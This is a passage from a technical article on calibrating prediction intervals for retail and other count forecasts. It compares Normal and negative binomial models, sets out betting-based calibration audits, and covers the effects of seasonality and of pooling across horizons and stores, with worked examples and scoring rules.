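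Splitting the forecasts by predicted mean revealed more faults. The negative binomial distributions were too wide for predicted means around 30 units, and the predicted means were too low above 80. The Poisson distributions were too narrow at every volume. Average sales were only 3.28 units a day, so errors at high volumes could have little effect on the overall score. High-volume forecasts were also scarce, which makes those results less certain, and Wick and colleagues warn that splitting the sample limits what the check can establish.

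Among products selling less than one unit a day, outcomes near the top of the predicted distribution were too common. This may be partly because the model restricts r to values of at least 1. It could not represent a product with a mean of 0.4 and r = 0.2, for instance, whose upper tail is much heavier than that of a product with the same mean and r = 1.

### A betting test for daily inspection

An auditor can also use the betting tests of Antonov and colleagues, which remain valid when results are checked daily, to look for faults in particular groups. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money, bets against the forecast of a chosen quantile, such as the 70% quantile, and rejects that forecast if the money reaches 20.

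Let α be the quantile level. Define Z as 1 − α if sales are at or below the forecast quantile, and as −α if they are above it. Before seeing day t's sales, the auditor chooses a stake λ. The auditor's money M then changes as follows:

M_t = M_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t Z_t)

A positive stake makes money when sales are at or below the quantile, and a negative stake makes money when they are above it. The stake must lie between −1/(1 − α) and 1/α so that the money never becomes negative.

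Suppose tomorrow is a promotion day and the auditor suspects that the 70% quantile is too low on such days. The auditor chooses λ = −0.5. If sales are above the quantile, Z is −0.7 and the money grows by a factor of 1.35. Otherwise, Z is 0.3 and the money shrinks by a factor of 0.85. If the quantile is correct, the expected factor is 0.3 × 1.35 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 1, so the bet is fair.

Suppose that one day in five, chosen at random, is a promotion day. The forecast quantile covers 50% of outcomes on promotion days and 75% on other days, which averages exactly 70%. An auditor who makes this bet on every promotion day and stakes nothing on other days increases the logarithm of the money by an average of 0.069 per promotion day. The money grows from 1 to 20 in about 44 promotion days, or 220 days in all. An auditor who does not know the promotion dates sees the correct 70% coverage and can expect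 no gain from any stake. Antonov and colleagues prove more generally that a test without the relevant information keeps its false-alarm guarantee, but its chance of detecting the fault is no higher than its false-alarm chance.

The auditor can safely inspect the results every day because each bet against a correct forecast is fair, whatever happened before, so no stopping rule can raise the expected money above 1. If the auditor stops on reaching 20, and p is the chance of ever reaching it, then 20p cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 5%. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds even if days are dependent or demand is unstable. The auditor must still choose each stake before seeing the outcome, which again rules out groups based on actual sales.

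Antonov and colleagues used the test to audit Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model, or foundation model. Such models learn from large collections of time series and can then forecast a new series without further training. The audit covered one-day-ahead forecasts of daily sales at 1,115 Rossmann stores, with a median of 391 forecasts per store. An algorithm learned from past results how much to stake in response to each feature, such as a promotion.

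Tests of average calibration rarely rejected Chronos-2's forecasts at central quantile levels. Tests that used promotion status or a marker for Saturdays rejected them far more often. The model had received both as inputs, so missing information cannot explain these failures. Another pretrained model, Moirai-2, had substantially higher rejection rates for all the features.

In the audit, Antonov and colleagues also combined many checks by averaging the money in 18 accounts, most of which bet on a single feature, and rejecting when the average reached 20. If all the other accounts lost everything, the remaining one would have to reach 360 to trigger a rejection. This rule keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less, but a rejection does not identify the feature responsible.

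These results are for single quantiles one day ahead, and the levels tested did not include 2.5% or 97.5%, so they do not give the coverage of 95% intervals. A rejection also does not show how large a fault is, so the forecaster still needs miss rates by group. For slow sellers, the test has to use the inequalities for discrete quantiles.

### Longer horizons and pretrained models

Pooling horizons can hide coverage errors even in a simple model. Simple exponential smoothing corrects its estimate of the level by a fixed share of each forecast error. With a share of 30% and a one-week-ahead error variance of σ², the error variance h weeks ahead is σ²[1 + 0.09(h − 1)], or about 2σ² at 13 weeks. If a forecaster pools the errors from all 13 horizons and uses their standard deviation for every 95% interval, average coverage with Normal errors is 94.9%, but coverage is 98.5% one week ahead and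 90.8% thirteen weeks ahead.

A fair comparison of horizons uses the same target weeks for each. Otherwise the one-week-ahead results might include a difficult December that the thirteen-week-ahead results leave out, and the difference between them would partly reflect the season.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested the effect of pooling forecast horizons for 14 pretrained models on 55 data sets, most of them not sales. It measured error as the average gap between the stated and observed probabilities at nine quantile levels, from 10% to 90%. The error was 40% higher on average when each horizon was scored separately than when they were pooled. Some increase is inevitable, because opposite errors can no longer cancel and smaller samples are noisier. But the differences between horizons were statistically significant in 76% to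 88% of the data sets tested, depending on the model.

The study also grouped forecasts by their predicted values. When the model Moirai-Small predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted traffic congestion in Seattle, 29% of speeds were above its 90% quantile. Both models erred in the opposite direction at the other end of the range of predicted values, so their average calibration looked good.

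Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, found that over- and under-coverage cancelled in a similar way in a simulation study of TimesFM-3, a pretrained model that Google released in August 2026. They generated series from nine processes at four lengths, which gave 36 scenarios of 200 series each, and forecast 12 steps ahead. They tested 80% intervals, the widest the model's output allows. Averaged over the nine processes, coverage was between 80.2% and 83.4% at every series length, but in single scenarios it ranged from 58.3% to 92.1%. Chance cannot explain the lowest figure, because the standard error would be only about 3 percentage points even if the 12 intervals for each series either all contained the outcomes or all missed them.

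Coverage did not fall over the first 12 steps, but it fell at longer horizons. In a separate run of 48 steps, TimesFM-3's coverage was 78.8% over steps 1 to 12 and 76.0% over steps 25 to 48. For automatically chosen ARIMA models, it fell from 76.0% to 72.0%. These figures are averages over nine processes, eight of which produce continuous values, so they are not evidence about intervals for counts and are a poor guide to coverage for any one kind of series.

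In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results for pretrained models. They tested five models on six data sets, including 70 series of daily sales from the M5 contest. The average error over nine quantile levels, from 10% to 90%, was near or below 5 percentage points on every data set except one on patents. It was generally lower than for ARIMA or N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each data set. On the M5 sales, it stayed near or below 5 points even 64 days ahead, but two of the five models had been trained on data that included M5. Low average errors also do not rule out opposite errors on promotion days or at high predicted volumes, and results for these quantile levels provide little information about the tails that determine a 95% interval.

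### Totals over a lead time or several stores

A shop that waits four weeks for a delivery needs an interval for total demand over those weeks. If the weeks are independent, the slow-moving item's total demand is negative binomial with a mean of 16 and r = 4, and its equal-tailed interval is 3 to 37. Its weekly interval is 0 to 16, so adding the limits for four weeks would give 0 to 64. This is far too wide because four weeks of exceptionally high demand in a row are very unlikely.

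The assumption of independence may also be wrong. Suppose the item's underlying buying rate varies between four-week periods but is constant within each one. Each single week still has the same negative binomial distribution, so the weekly interval remains correct. But the four-week total has r = 1 instead of 4, and its standard deviation rises from 8.9 to 16.5 units. The table gives the chance that total demand exceeds each of three upper limits.

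| Upper limit | Basis | Chance of exceeding it, independent weeks | Chance of exceeding it, shared rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 97.5% quantile for independent weeks | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| 60 | 97.5% quantile for a shared rate | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| 64 | Sum of the weekly limits | 0.02% | 1.9% |

A shop that wrongly assumes independence would run short four times as often as intended, even though each week's coverage would look correct when checked.

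Summed limits can also be too narrow. A depot might stock 100 spare parts, each with an independent 2% chance of a one-unit order in any week. The 97.5% quantile for each part is zero, so the sum is also zero. But the depot receives at least one order in 87% of weeks, and the 97.5% quantile for the total is 5 units.

Totals across stores depend on the correlation between their forecast errors. Sales in all stores may rise before Christmas, but this adds no error if the forecasts allow for the rise correctly. An unexpected heatwave does add error, because it affects many stores at once. If m stores have the same error variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between each pair of errors, the design effect from pooled tests also multiplies the variance of the total error, which becomes

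mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.05 and Normal errors, a 95% interval that assumes independence covers the total 90% of the time for 10 stores and only 58% of the time for 100 stores. Each store's own interval can have exactly 95% coverage in both cases.

The forecaster therefore has to build an interval for the total and backtest it directly. This requires a long history, because there is only one total across all stores per date. A year of weekly data contains 52 one-week totals, but only 13 non-overlapping four-week totals.

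Such undercoverage has occurred in real disease forecasts. In *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, Huang (2026) forecast weekly cases of four diseases in Japan's 47 prefectures. The model uses a negative binomial distribution for each prefecture and treats the prefectures as independent given past counts. Its 95% intervals for national totals covered only 81% to 92% of weeks, and Huang identifies the independence assumption as the weakness.

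An average correlation of only 0.027 between the 47 prefectures' forecast errors would be enough to reduce coverage from 95% to 81%, if the errors had equal variances and their total were roughly Normal. Errors in the prefectures' own means or spreads could also contribute. A retailer would have to estimate the correlation between shops from its own forecast errors, because these data are disease cases, not sales.

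## Additive and multiplicative seasonality

A forecaster can model seasonal demand by adding the same number of units to the forecast every peak season (additive seasonality) or by raising the forecast by the same percentage (multiplicative seasonality). The two methods agree while underlying demand is stable but diverge when it grows or shrinks, and the wrong one then puts the whole interval too high or too low. Choosing the right method does not fix the separate problem of a spread that stays the same all year.

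### Two equations for the mean

Let ℓ be the level, meaning average demand with the seasonal pattern removed, and let s be the effect of the current season. The forecast mean is

additive: μ = ℓ + s

multiplicative: μ = ℓ × s

If an item has a level of 10 units a week and sells 15 in peak weeks, the additive effect is +5 and the multiplicative factor is 1.5. If the level rises to 20, the additive forecast for a peak week is 25 and the multiplicative one is 30.

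Exponential smoothing revises both the level and the seasonal effect after each observation. Its best-known seasonal version is the Holt–Winters method. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, write the additive form as a statistical model. Without its trend term, the model is

y_t = ℓ_{t−1} + s_{t−m} + e_t

ℓ_t = ℓ_{t−1} + αe_t

s_t = s_{t−m} + γe_t

Here m is the number of seasons in a year, α and γ are smoothing weights, and e_t is the forecast error, whose variance is the same in every period.

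The multiplicative form comes from Ord, Koehler and Snyder (1995), in *Estimation and Prediction for a Class of Dynamic Nonlinear Statistical Models*. Again without the trend, it is

y_t = ℓ_{t−1} × s_{t−m} × (1 + e_t)

ℓ_t = ℓ_{t−1}(1 + αe_t)

s_t = s_{t−m}(1 + γe_t)

The error is now relative to the mean. If e_t has a standard deviation of 0.2, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 20% of the mean, which is 3 units at a mean of 15 and 6 at a mean of 30. Switching from the first model to the second therefore changes the spread as well as the seasonal mean.

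In a regression, the forecaster gives each season k a coefficient d_k. With a linear trend, the three usual models are

Normal: y_t = β₀ + β₁t + d_k + error

negative binomial, identity link: μ_t = β₀ + β₁t + d_k

negative binomial, log link: log μ_t = β₀ + β₁t + d_k

The link is the function of the mean that the regression sets equal to the sum β₀ + β₁t + d_k. The identity link leaves the mean as it is, so seasonal effects are additive. The log link makes them multiplicative, because taking exponentials of both sides gives μ_t = exp(β₀ + β₁t) × exp(d_k). A seasonal coefficient d_k of 0.405 therefore multiplies mean demand by 1.5 at any level. The log link also turns the linear trend into a constant percentage growth rate.

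*Scalable model selection for count time series with structural breaks* (Filosi, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) reports multiplicative holiday effects on weekly organ transplants. Italy had 20.7% fewer transplants from living donors in holiday weeks, which corresponds to a log-link coefficient of about −0.23.

Under a log link, all other effects multiply too. If a promotion doubles sales and the peak season raises them by half, a promotion in the peak season triples them. For an item with a level of 10, the forecast is then 30 units, whereas an additive model that estimated the two effects separately, as +10 and +5, would forecast 25.

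### Zeros, logarithms and negative means

A log link takes the logarithm of the mean rather than of the sales data. The mean is positive even for an item that sells nothing in most weeks, so the data can include any number of zeros. A model of logged sales cannot use zeros because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Bastianin, Galeotti and Manera (2018), in *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals*, had this problem with daily calls to an Italian energy company, whose call centre closed on public holidays. They replaced each zero with the number of calls a week earlier, fitted their models, then set the forecasts to zero for days when the centre was closed. This works when the zeros fall on known dates, but a shop does not know in advance which weeks a slow seller will have no sales.

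Another common workaround is to model log(1 + y), which is defined at zero but distorts the mean. For the slow-moving item with μ = 4 and r = 1, the average of log(1 + y) is about 1.25. Converting that back to units gives a forecast of 2.5 instead of 4.

Taking logs causes a milder problem even when the data contain no zeros. If logged demand is Normal, the exponential of its mean is the median of demand, which is below the mean. The standard correction adds half the error variance before taking the exponential. Bastianin and colleagues tested this correction with four models at each of three call centres. It reduced the root mean squared error in all eight Israeli and US comparisons, by up to 29%, but raised it by 3% to 5% in the four Italian ones. Interval limits don't need the correction, because the exponential of the 97.5% quantile of logged demand is the 97.5% quantile of demand.

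Additive seasonality can produce a negative mean. Suppose an item has a level of 10 and an off-season effect of −8, so it sells 2 units a week out of season. If the level falls to 6, the additive forecast is −2. A Normal model will still produce an interval around −2, but a negative binomial distribution cannot have a negative mean, so a negative binomial model with an identity link fails. The multiplicative factor for the same season is 0.2, which gives a forecast of 1.2.

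Debaly and Zotsa-Ngoufack (2026) explain in *Uniform Gaussian Approximation for The Quasi-Likelihood Estimator* that identity-link count models need restrictions on their coefficients to keep the mean positive, while log-link models do not. They also describe a compromise, the softplus link, which sets the mean to c × log(1 + exp(x/c)), where x is the additive sum and c is a positive constant. With c = 1, a sum of 20 gives a mean of 20.00 and a sum of 5 gives 5.01, so effects are almost exactly additive at ordinary levels. A sum of −2 gives 0.13, so the mean stays positive even when the sum is negative. This link suits an item whose seasonal effect is a fixed number of units but whose sales sometimes fall close to zero.

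### Four combinations, not two

The form of the seasonal mean and the behaviour of the variance are separate choices. Ord and colleagues point out that their framework lets a forecaster model the two separately, although their Holt–Winters model does not. The table shows the four combinations.

| | Same variance in every season | Variance grows with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Additive mean | Normal regression on season; additive Holt–Winters | Negative binomial regression with identity link |
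| Multiplicative mean | Normal regression with log link | Negative binomial regression with log link; multiplicative Holt–Winters with relative errors |

The two models in the bottom right-hand cell behave alike only for fast sellers. Relative errors with standard deviation σ give a variance of σ²μ², whereas the negative binomial variance is μ + μ²/r. If σ² = 1/r, the two variances differ only by the Poisson term μ. With r = 5, that term is 5% of the negative binomial variance at a mean of 100 but half of it at a mean of 5.

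Forecasters often compare the top left cell with the bottom right one, because an additive Normal model and a log-link negative binomial are common defaults. If the negative binomial performs better, the reason may be the distribution, the growing variance or the multiplicative seasonality. A forecaster who attributes the whole improvement to the distribution could replace a Normal model that only needed a different seasonal form.

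A fairer comparison keeps the seasonality fixed. Prophetverse's software tutorial *Count data with negative binomial model* does this by fitting the same multiplicative daily, weekly and yearly patterns to hourly pedestrian counts in Melbourne, first with a Normal distribution and then with a negative binomial. Some of the Normal model's forecasts are negative, so multiplicative seasonality alone does not prevent impossible values for counts. The tutorial compares the two models only by plotting their forecasts, so it gives no evidence about coverage.

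### Correct means with the wrong spread

Suppose an item's mean weekly demand is 5 in low season and 20 in high season, and each season covers half the weeks. Demand is negative binomial with r = 5, so its variance is 5 + 25/5 = 10 in low weeks and 20 + 400/5 = 100 in high weeks. A forecaster fits a Normal model with the correct mean for each season but a single variance for the whole year. The estimated variance is the average of the two, 55, so the standard deviation is 7.4 and every 95% interval extends 14.5 units on each side of the mean.

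The table compares this with a Normal model that has the right variance in each season and with the equal-tailed negative binomial interval.

| | Normal, pooled variance | Normal, own variance | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval in low weeks | −9.5 to 19.5 | −1.2 to 11.2 | 0 to 12 |
| Interval in high weeks | 5.5 to 34.5 | 0.4 to 39.6 | 5 to 43 |
| Coverage in low weeks | 99.9% | 96.2% | 97.5% |
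| Coverage in high weeks | 88.1% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Coverage over the year | 94.0% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| Upper miss rate in high weeks | 8.7% | 4.4% | 2.5% |

Over the year, the pooled Normal interval covers demand in 94.0% of weeks. A test of total coverage would need about 4,000 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting this shortfall from 95%. But in high season, when stock matters most, demand exceeds the upper limit in 8.7% of weeks, more than three times the 2.5% target.

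Choosing between additive and multiplicative seasonality cannot fix this fault, because both means are already correct. Giving each season its own variance restores high-season coverage to 95.6%. Too many observations still fall above the upper limit because the Normal distribution is symmetric.

### A peak that grows with the level

A model can also have a suitable distribution but the wrong seasonal form. For example, the item with a level of 10 sells an average of 15 units in peak weeks, and its demand is negative binomial with r = 10. The level then doubles to 20, and the true peak mean rises to 30 because customers buy 50% more than usual in peak weeks whatever the level. An additive model that has adjusted to the new level still adds 5 units, so it forecasts 25.

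The 97.5% quantile of a negative binomial with mean 25 and r = 10 is 46 units. The true mean in peak weeks is 30, so demand exceeds 46 units in 7.8% of those weeks, compared with the 2.3% that the model predicts. The correct upper limit is 55 units.

The next table adds two Normal models to the comparison. The first uses a constant variance estimated before sales doubled. At that time, half of the weeks were peak weeks with a variance of 37.5 and the other half were ordinary weeks with a variance of 20, so the pooled estimate is 28.75. The second model uses the negative binomial variance formula. Each cell gives the upper limit for a peak week at the new level and the chance that demand exceeds it.

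| Seasonal mean | Normal, constant variance | Normal, variance μ + μ²/r | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, 25 units | 35.5 (28.0%) | 43.3 (11.4%) | 46 (7.8%) |
| Multiplicative, 30 units | 40.5 (16.4%) | 51.5 (3.9%) | 55 (2.2%) |

Replacing the additive Normal model with the log-link negative binomial reduces the upper miss rate from 28.0% to 2.2%. How much of this reduction is due to the seasonal form depends on the order of the changes. Correcting the seasonality first lowers the rate by 11.6 percentage points, from 28.0% to 16.4%. Correcting it after changing the distribution lowers the rate by only 5.6 points. There is no single right way to divide the reduction between the two changes, so a fair report gives the results for every combination of seasonal form and distribution.

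In both rows, most of the improvement from left to right comes from letting the variance grow. The negative binomial's shape contributes less, but it is needed to bring the upper miss rate below 2.5%.

An additive exponential smoothing model would eventually adjust to the larger peak, but it updates each week's seasonal effect only once a year. If γ is 0.2 and the level stays at 20, the shortfall of 5 units shrinks to about 4 after one peak season and 3.2 after two.

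The same error makes forecasts too high out of season. Suppose the item's demand in quiet weeks is half its average, which the additive model estimated as a difference of −5. At the new level of 20, it forecasts 15 instead of 10. Its lower limit is 5, and demand falls below that in 9.0% of quiet weeks. As sales grow, an additive model of a multiplicative pattern therefore produces upper misses in peak weeks and lower misses in quiet weeks, and annual averages partly hide both.

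Multiplicative seasonality can also be the wrong choice. If the extra 5 units come from one school that places the same order every September, the true peak mean after sales double is 25. A multiplicative model forecasts 30 and sets the upper limit at 55, when 46 would be enough. Demand will rarely exceed 55, but the shop will hold nine unnecessary units in every peak week.

### Evidence from call centres, shops and hospitals

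Few published studies change the seasonal form of a count forecast while keeping everything else the same. The call-centre study by Bastianin and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the variance. They forecast daily calls one day ahead for an Italian energy company and for banks in Israel and the United States. Their Poisson and negative binomial models both use the previous day's calls and the day of the week, so they differ mainly in variance.

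The table also includes a regression of log calls on weekday, with constant variance on the log scale. The score is the ranked probability score, which measures the accuracy of the whole predictive distribution and is lower for better forecasts.

| | Israel | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average calls a day | 1,000 | 31,000 | 45,000 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, Poisson | 26.1% | 6.2% | 3.6% |
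| Coverage, negative binomial | 100% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| Coverage, regression on logged calls | 100% | 97.2% | 92.5% |
| Score, Poisson | 1,651 | 11,174 | 10,224 |
| Score, negative binomial | 836 | 4,801 | 5,048 |
| Score, regression on logged calls | 661 | 3,967 | 4,133 |

The Poisson intervals fail because they are too narrow at high volumes. At 31,000 calls, the 95% interval extends only about 1.1% on each side of the mean. The negative binomial model corrects the coverage in Italy and the United States, but the regression on logged calls scores better in all three countries. That regression also uses the call counts from seven and eight days earlier, so its advantage may come from a better forecast of the mean. No two of the study's 14 models differ only in whether seasonality is additive or multiplicative, so the results cannot show which form is better for call centres.

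Holt–Winters smoothing can also supply the mean of a count distribution. *Density Forecasting of Intraday Call Center Arrivals* builds a Poisson model on a version with daily and weekly cycles.

de Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021), in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*, used smoothing with a negative binomial distribution in the M5 contest. Their model multiplies an item's level by factors for the month, the weekday, the day of the month and special events such as Easter. After each day, it divides sales by the combined factor before updating the level. Suppose the level is 2, the factor is 1.5 and the shop sells 6 units. The adjusted sales are 6/1.5 = 4, and with a smoothing weight of 0.1 the new level is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2.

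A slow-selling item has too few sales to show its own seasonal pattern clearly, so de Rezende and colleagues calculated seasonal factors for each department in each store and applied them to every item in that department. Multiplicative factors make this easy because the same percentage can apply to an item that sells one unit a day and to one that sells fifty. But an item whose seasonal pattern differs from its department's gets the wrong factors.

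The model came sixth of 909 entries overall and first for individual products in individual stores. De Rezende and colleagues argue that retail fluctuations scale with average sales, which favours the multiplicative form. They did not test an additive version, so the ranking is evidence for the model as a whole, not for multiplicative seasonality in particular. The model's variance is a constant multiple of the mean, so it grows more slowly towards a seasonal peak than it would with a fixed r.

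Filosi and colleagues fitted 108,040 models to the total numbers of transplants from living and deceased donors, varying the link (identity or log), the distribution (Poisson or negative binomial), and the past values and other predictors included. They selected models with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The selected models covered between 93.8% and 97% of the weeks used to fit them. These figures are not evidence about which link gives better coverage of new data, because they describe only the selected models and the weeks they were fitted to.

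### When the spread has its own season

A model's 95% intervals may have the wrong coverage even if its seasonality is multiplicative and its variance grows with the mean. Duerst and Schöley (2024), in *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths*, forecast weekly deaths in 23 European countries up to two years ahead. Their standard model was a negative binomial regression with a log link, a trend, a smooth yearly pattern and one dispersion parameter for all seasons. They fitted it to five years of data at a time and tested its 95% intervals on later weeks between 2016 and 2018.

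They compared these intervals with empirical ones, which they built by fitting a skewed distribution to the model's errors in earlier test periods. The distribution's spread and skewness could change over the year. The interval score in the table penalises wide intervals and observations that fall outside them, so lower scores are better.

| | Whole year | Dec–Feb | Mar–May | Jun–Aug | Sep–Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
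| Coverage, negative binomial | 93% | 85% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| Coverage, empirical | 91% | 89% | 89% | 91% | 94% |
| Interval score, negative binomial | 0.365 | 0.553 | 0.376 | 0.287 | 0.248 |
| Interval score, empirical | 0.346 | 0.467 | 0.369 | 0.310 | 0.241 |

The negative binomial intervals had better annual coverage, at 93% against 91%, but demand fell outside them in 15% of winter weeks and only 1% of autumn weeks. The empirical intervals scored better over the whole year and in every season except summer, although they were still too narrow on average.

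Duerst and Schöley attribute the seasonal differences in spread mainly to influenza. The model's yearly pattern includes the rise in deaths every winter, but the severity of the influenza season varies widely from year to year. Heatwaves have a similar, smaller effect in summer. With a fixed r and large counts, the model's standard deviation is nearly the same percentage of the mean all year, so it cannot represent a season with both more deaths and more variation relative to the mean.

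If forecast errors were Normal and centred on zero, 85% coverage in winter would mean that their true standard deviation was 36% larger than the model assumed, and 99% coverage in autumn would mean that it was 24% smaller. Since the standard deviation is roughly proportional to 1/√r at high counts, the winter r would have to be about a third of the autumn r. This is an approximation, because the results pool 23 countries and some of the winter misses may come from biased means.

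With the standard intervals, deaths 8% to 12% above the forecast would count as unusual in most countries at any time of year. The seasonal intervals raise this threshold to as much as 16%, and higher still for small populations. A health agency using the standard intervals would therefore raise too many alarms in winter.

These weekly death counts are much larger than the weekly sales of most products, but a retailer could have the same problem with goods whose peak depends on something unpredictable, such as ice cream in a hot summer or cough medicine in a bad winter. A model can allow for this by letting the dispersion depend on the season. Ziel recommends GAMLSS, a family of regression models, for the Walmart data because they can model the scale of a negative binomial as well as its mean. Kong and Lund (2021), in *Seasonal Count Time Series*, go further by letting every season have its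 own count distribution, and apply their model to the number of rainy days per week in Seattle. Twenty years of rainfall records can support such a flexible model, but three years of sales give only three observations for each week of the year. With so little data, a shop would do better to estimate one r for the peak season and another for the rest of the year.

### Choosing the seasonal form

Software defaults are a poor guide to whether seasonality should be additive or multiplicative. Prophet, an open-source forecasting program from Facebook, uses additive seasonality unless the user changes a setting. In its documentation's example of monthly airline passengers, the default fits a seasonal swing that is too large in the early years and too small in the later ones. Switching the setting to multiplicative also makes holiday effects multiplicative, unless the user specifies otherwise.

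The forecaster can choose in three steps:

1. Plot the seasonal range against the level. For each year, calculate average sales, and subtract the average of the quiet weeks from the average of the peak weeks. If the level goes from 10 to 14 to 20 and the difference goes from 5 to 7 to 10, the pattern is multiplicative. If the difference stays near 5, it is additive.
2. Backtest both seasonal forms with each distribution, using the same origins, and compare their out-of-sample results with a proper scoring rule. The test period should include weeks when the level was well above or below its average in the training data, because otherwise the two forms will give nearly the same forecasts.
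3. Count the upper and lower misses in each season, as for any other group of forecasts.

The first step should use seasonal averages rather than the highest and lowest weeks, because the gap between the extremes grows with the level even without seasonality. For an item with r = 5, the standard deviation of weekly demand rises from 3.2 to 10 when the mean rises from 5 to 20, so a plot of the extremes would suggest multiplicative seasonality where none exists.

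The third step helps identify the fault. If misses are mostly above the interval in the peak season and mostly below it in the quiet season, the model's seasonal effect is too small, as it was for the additive model after sales doubled. If the peak season has too many misses on both sides, the forecast mean may be right but the spread is too small. For slow sellers, a lower limit of zero rules out misses below the interval, so the forecaster should also compare average sales with the average forecast in each season.

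This check needs about 185 winter forecasts to detect coverage of 90% instead of 95%. With a 13-week winter, one item supplies only 13 weekly forecasts a year, so collecting enough from it would take more than 14 years. Pooling items provides more forecasts, but a single unusual winter can affect all the items, so the test should include several winters.

### When the choice hardly matters

The two forms can differ only if the level changes. In a regression whose only predictors are the seasons, the identity and log links give identical fitted means, because both reproduce the average of each season. More generally, suppose a season raises demand by a share a, learnt at level ℓ₀, and the level then moves to ℓ₁. The gap between the two forecasts is

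ℓ₁(1 + a) − (ℓ₁ + aℓ₀) = a(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)

For the item whose level doubled, the gap between the additive and multiplicative forecasts is 0.5 × 10 = 5 units. With a seasonal peak of 10% and a level that rises from 10 to 12, the gap is only 0.2 units. Demand in those peak weeks has a standard deviation of about 5.5 units at r = 10, so the choice between additive and multiplicative seasonality would have almost no effect on coverage.

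The choice between additive and multiplicative seasonality may matter even when the sales history is too short to settle it. One year of sales includes each season only once, so it cannot show how the seasonal pattern changes with the level of demand. A second year may not be enough. If an item has four peak weeks a year, with mean demand of 30 and r = 10, the average demand in those weeks has a standard error of √(120/4) = 5.5 units, which is larger than the 5-unit gap between the two forms. Averaging over 25 similar items with independent errors would reduce the standard error to 1.1 units. Without such items, the forecaster has to rely on knowledge of the product, such as whether the extra sales come from all customers buying more or from a fixed order.

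## Comparing the Normal and negative binomial on the same data

A coverage test can show that a set of intervals is faulty, but it cannot rank two sets that differ in both miss rate and width. Ranking them requires a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution or quantile. Comparisons using such rules mostly favour the negative binomial over the Normal for small counts, but the negative binomial sometimes does worse, and few published studies change only the distribution.

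### Changing only the distribution

In a fair comparison, both models use the same predictors, past values and seasonal form. Otherwise, a difference in coverage could come from the seasonal pattern rather than the distribution. The forecaster also uses the same forecast origins for both models, refits both at every origin, and builds and rounds their intervals by the same rules.

The two models can produce different fitted means even when they use the same formula for the mean. A Normal model with constant variance minimises the sum of squared errors, so every week counts equally. The negative binomial likelihood gives each week a weight of roughly 1/(μ + μ²/r). With r = 1, a week with a mean of 4 gets 21 times the weight of a week with a mean of 20. The negative binomial may therefore perform better because it estimates the mean better rather than because its shape is right. The forecaster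 can check this by repeating the comparison with both distributions using means from the same fit. Adding a Normal model with variance μ + μ²/r separates the effect of the variance from that of the shape.

The scores should then be paired by date. Let d_t be the Normal's score minus the negative binomial's, averaged over all items on date t. The average of d_t over T dates estimates the negative binomial's advantage. If the values of d_t are independent, the standard error of this average is their standard deviation divided by √T. For overlapping forecasts h weeks ahead, the standard error calculation must also include the covariances between values of d_t less than h weeks apart.

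### Interval, quantile and ranked probability scores

The interval score adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval. For a 95% interval from L to U and an outcome y, it is

(U − L) + 40 × max(L − y, 0) + 40 × max(y − U, 0)

The multiplier 40 is 2/0.05, and lower scores are better. Raising the upper limit by one unit adds 1 to the width but takes 40 off the penalty whenever demand is above the old limit. This lowers the expected score if demand exceeds the old limit with probability above 1/40, or 2.5%. The best upper limit is therefore the 97.5% quantile, and by the same reasoning the best lower limit is the 2.5% quantile. Because equal-tailed intervals get the best expected scores, the score is the wrong measure for a user who wants the shortest range with 95% coverage.

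The quantile score judges one limit at a time. For a forecast q of the τ quantile, it is

τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

At τ = 0.975, the quantile score penalizes demand above the limit 39 times as heavily per unit as demand below it. The interval score is 40 times the sum of the quantile scores of the two limits. If both models put the lower limit at zero, only the upper limit can make their interval scores differ. Some papers double the quantile score, which does not affect rankings.

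The ranked probability score covers the whole distribution. With F(k) as the forecast probability of k units or fewer, it is

Σ [F(k) − 1(y ≤ k)]²

where the sum runs over all counts k from zero upwards, and 1(y ≤ k) is 1 if the outcome is k or less and 0 otherwise. Weiß, Homburg and colleagues (2021), in *On PMF-Forecasting for Count Processes*, give a useful formula for the cost of a wrong forecast. On average, its score exceeds that of the true distribution by the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of cumulative probabilities.

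Another common measure is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome, where higher is better. A Normal density is not comparable with a count probability on this measure, because a density can exceed 1. Suppose daily demand is Poisson with a mean of 0.02, so the item sells nothing on 98% of days. A Normal with the same mean and variance has a density of 2.79 at zero. Its average log density is 0.54, while the true distribution's average log probability is −0.10, so the Normal appears to be the better forecast. Once the forecaster converts the Normal into probabilities for whole numbers, as for the PIT, its average falls to −0.17.

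Weiß and colleagues found that leaving the half unit on either side of each whole number out of this conversion made the squared errors of the Normal forecasts five to ten times larger.

### Scoring the slow-moving item

For the item with μ = 4 and r = 1, the Normal interval looked better on raw coverage, at 94.5% against 97.7% for the equal-tailed negative binomial interval. The interval score reverses that verdict. With a lower limit of zero and an upper limit of U units, the expected score is

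U + 40 × 5 × 0.8^(U + 1)

because demand exceeds U with probability 0.8^(U + 1), and by 5 units on average when it does. The table also includes the Normal interval before rounding.

| Interval | Source | Coverage | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.8 to 12.8 | Normal | 94.5% | 26.8 |
| 0 to 12.8 | Normal, cut at zero | 94.5% | 22.1 |
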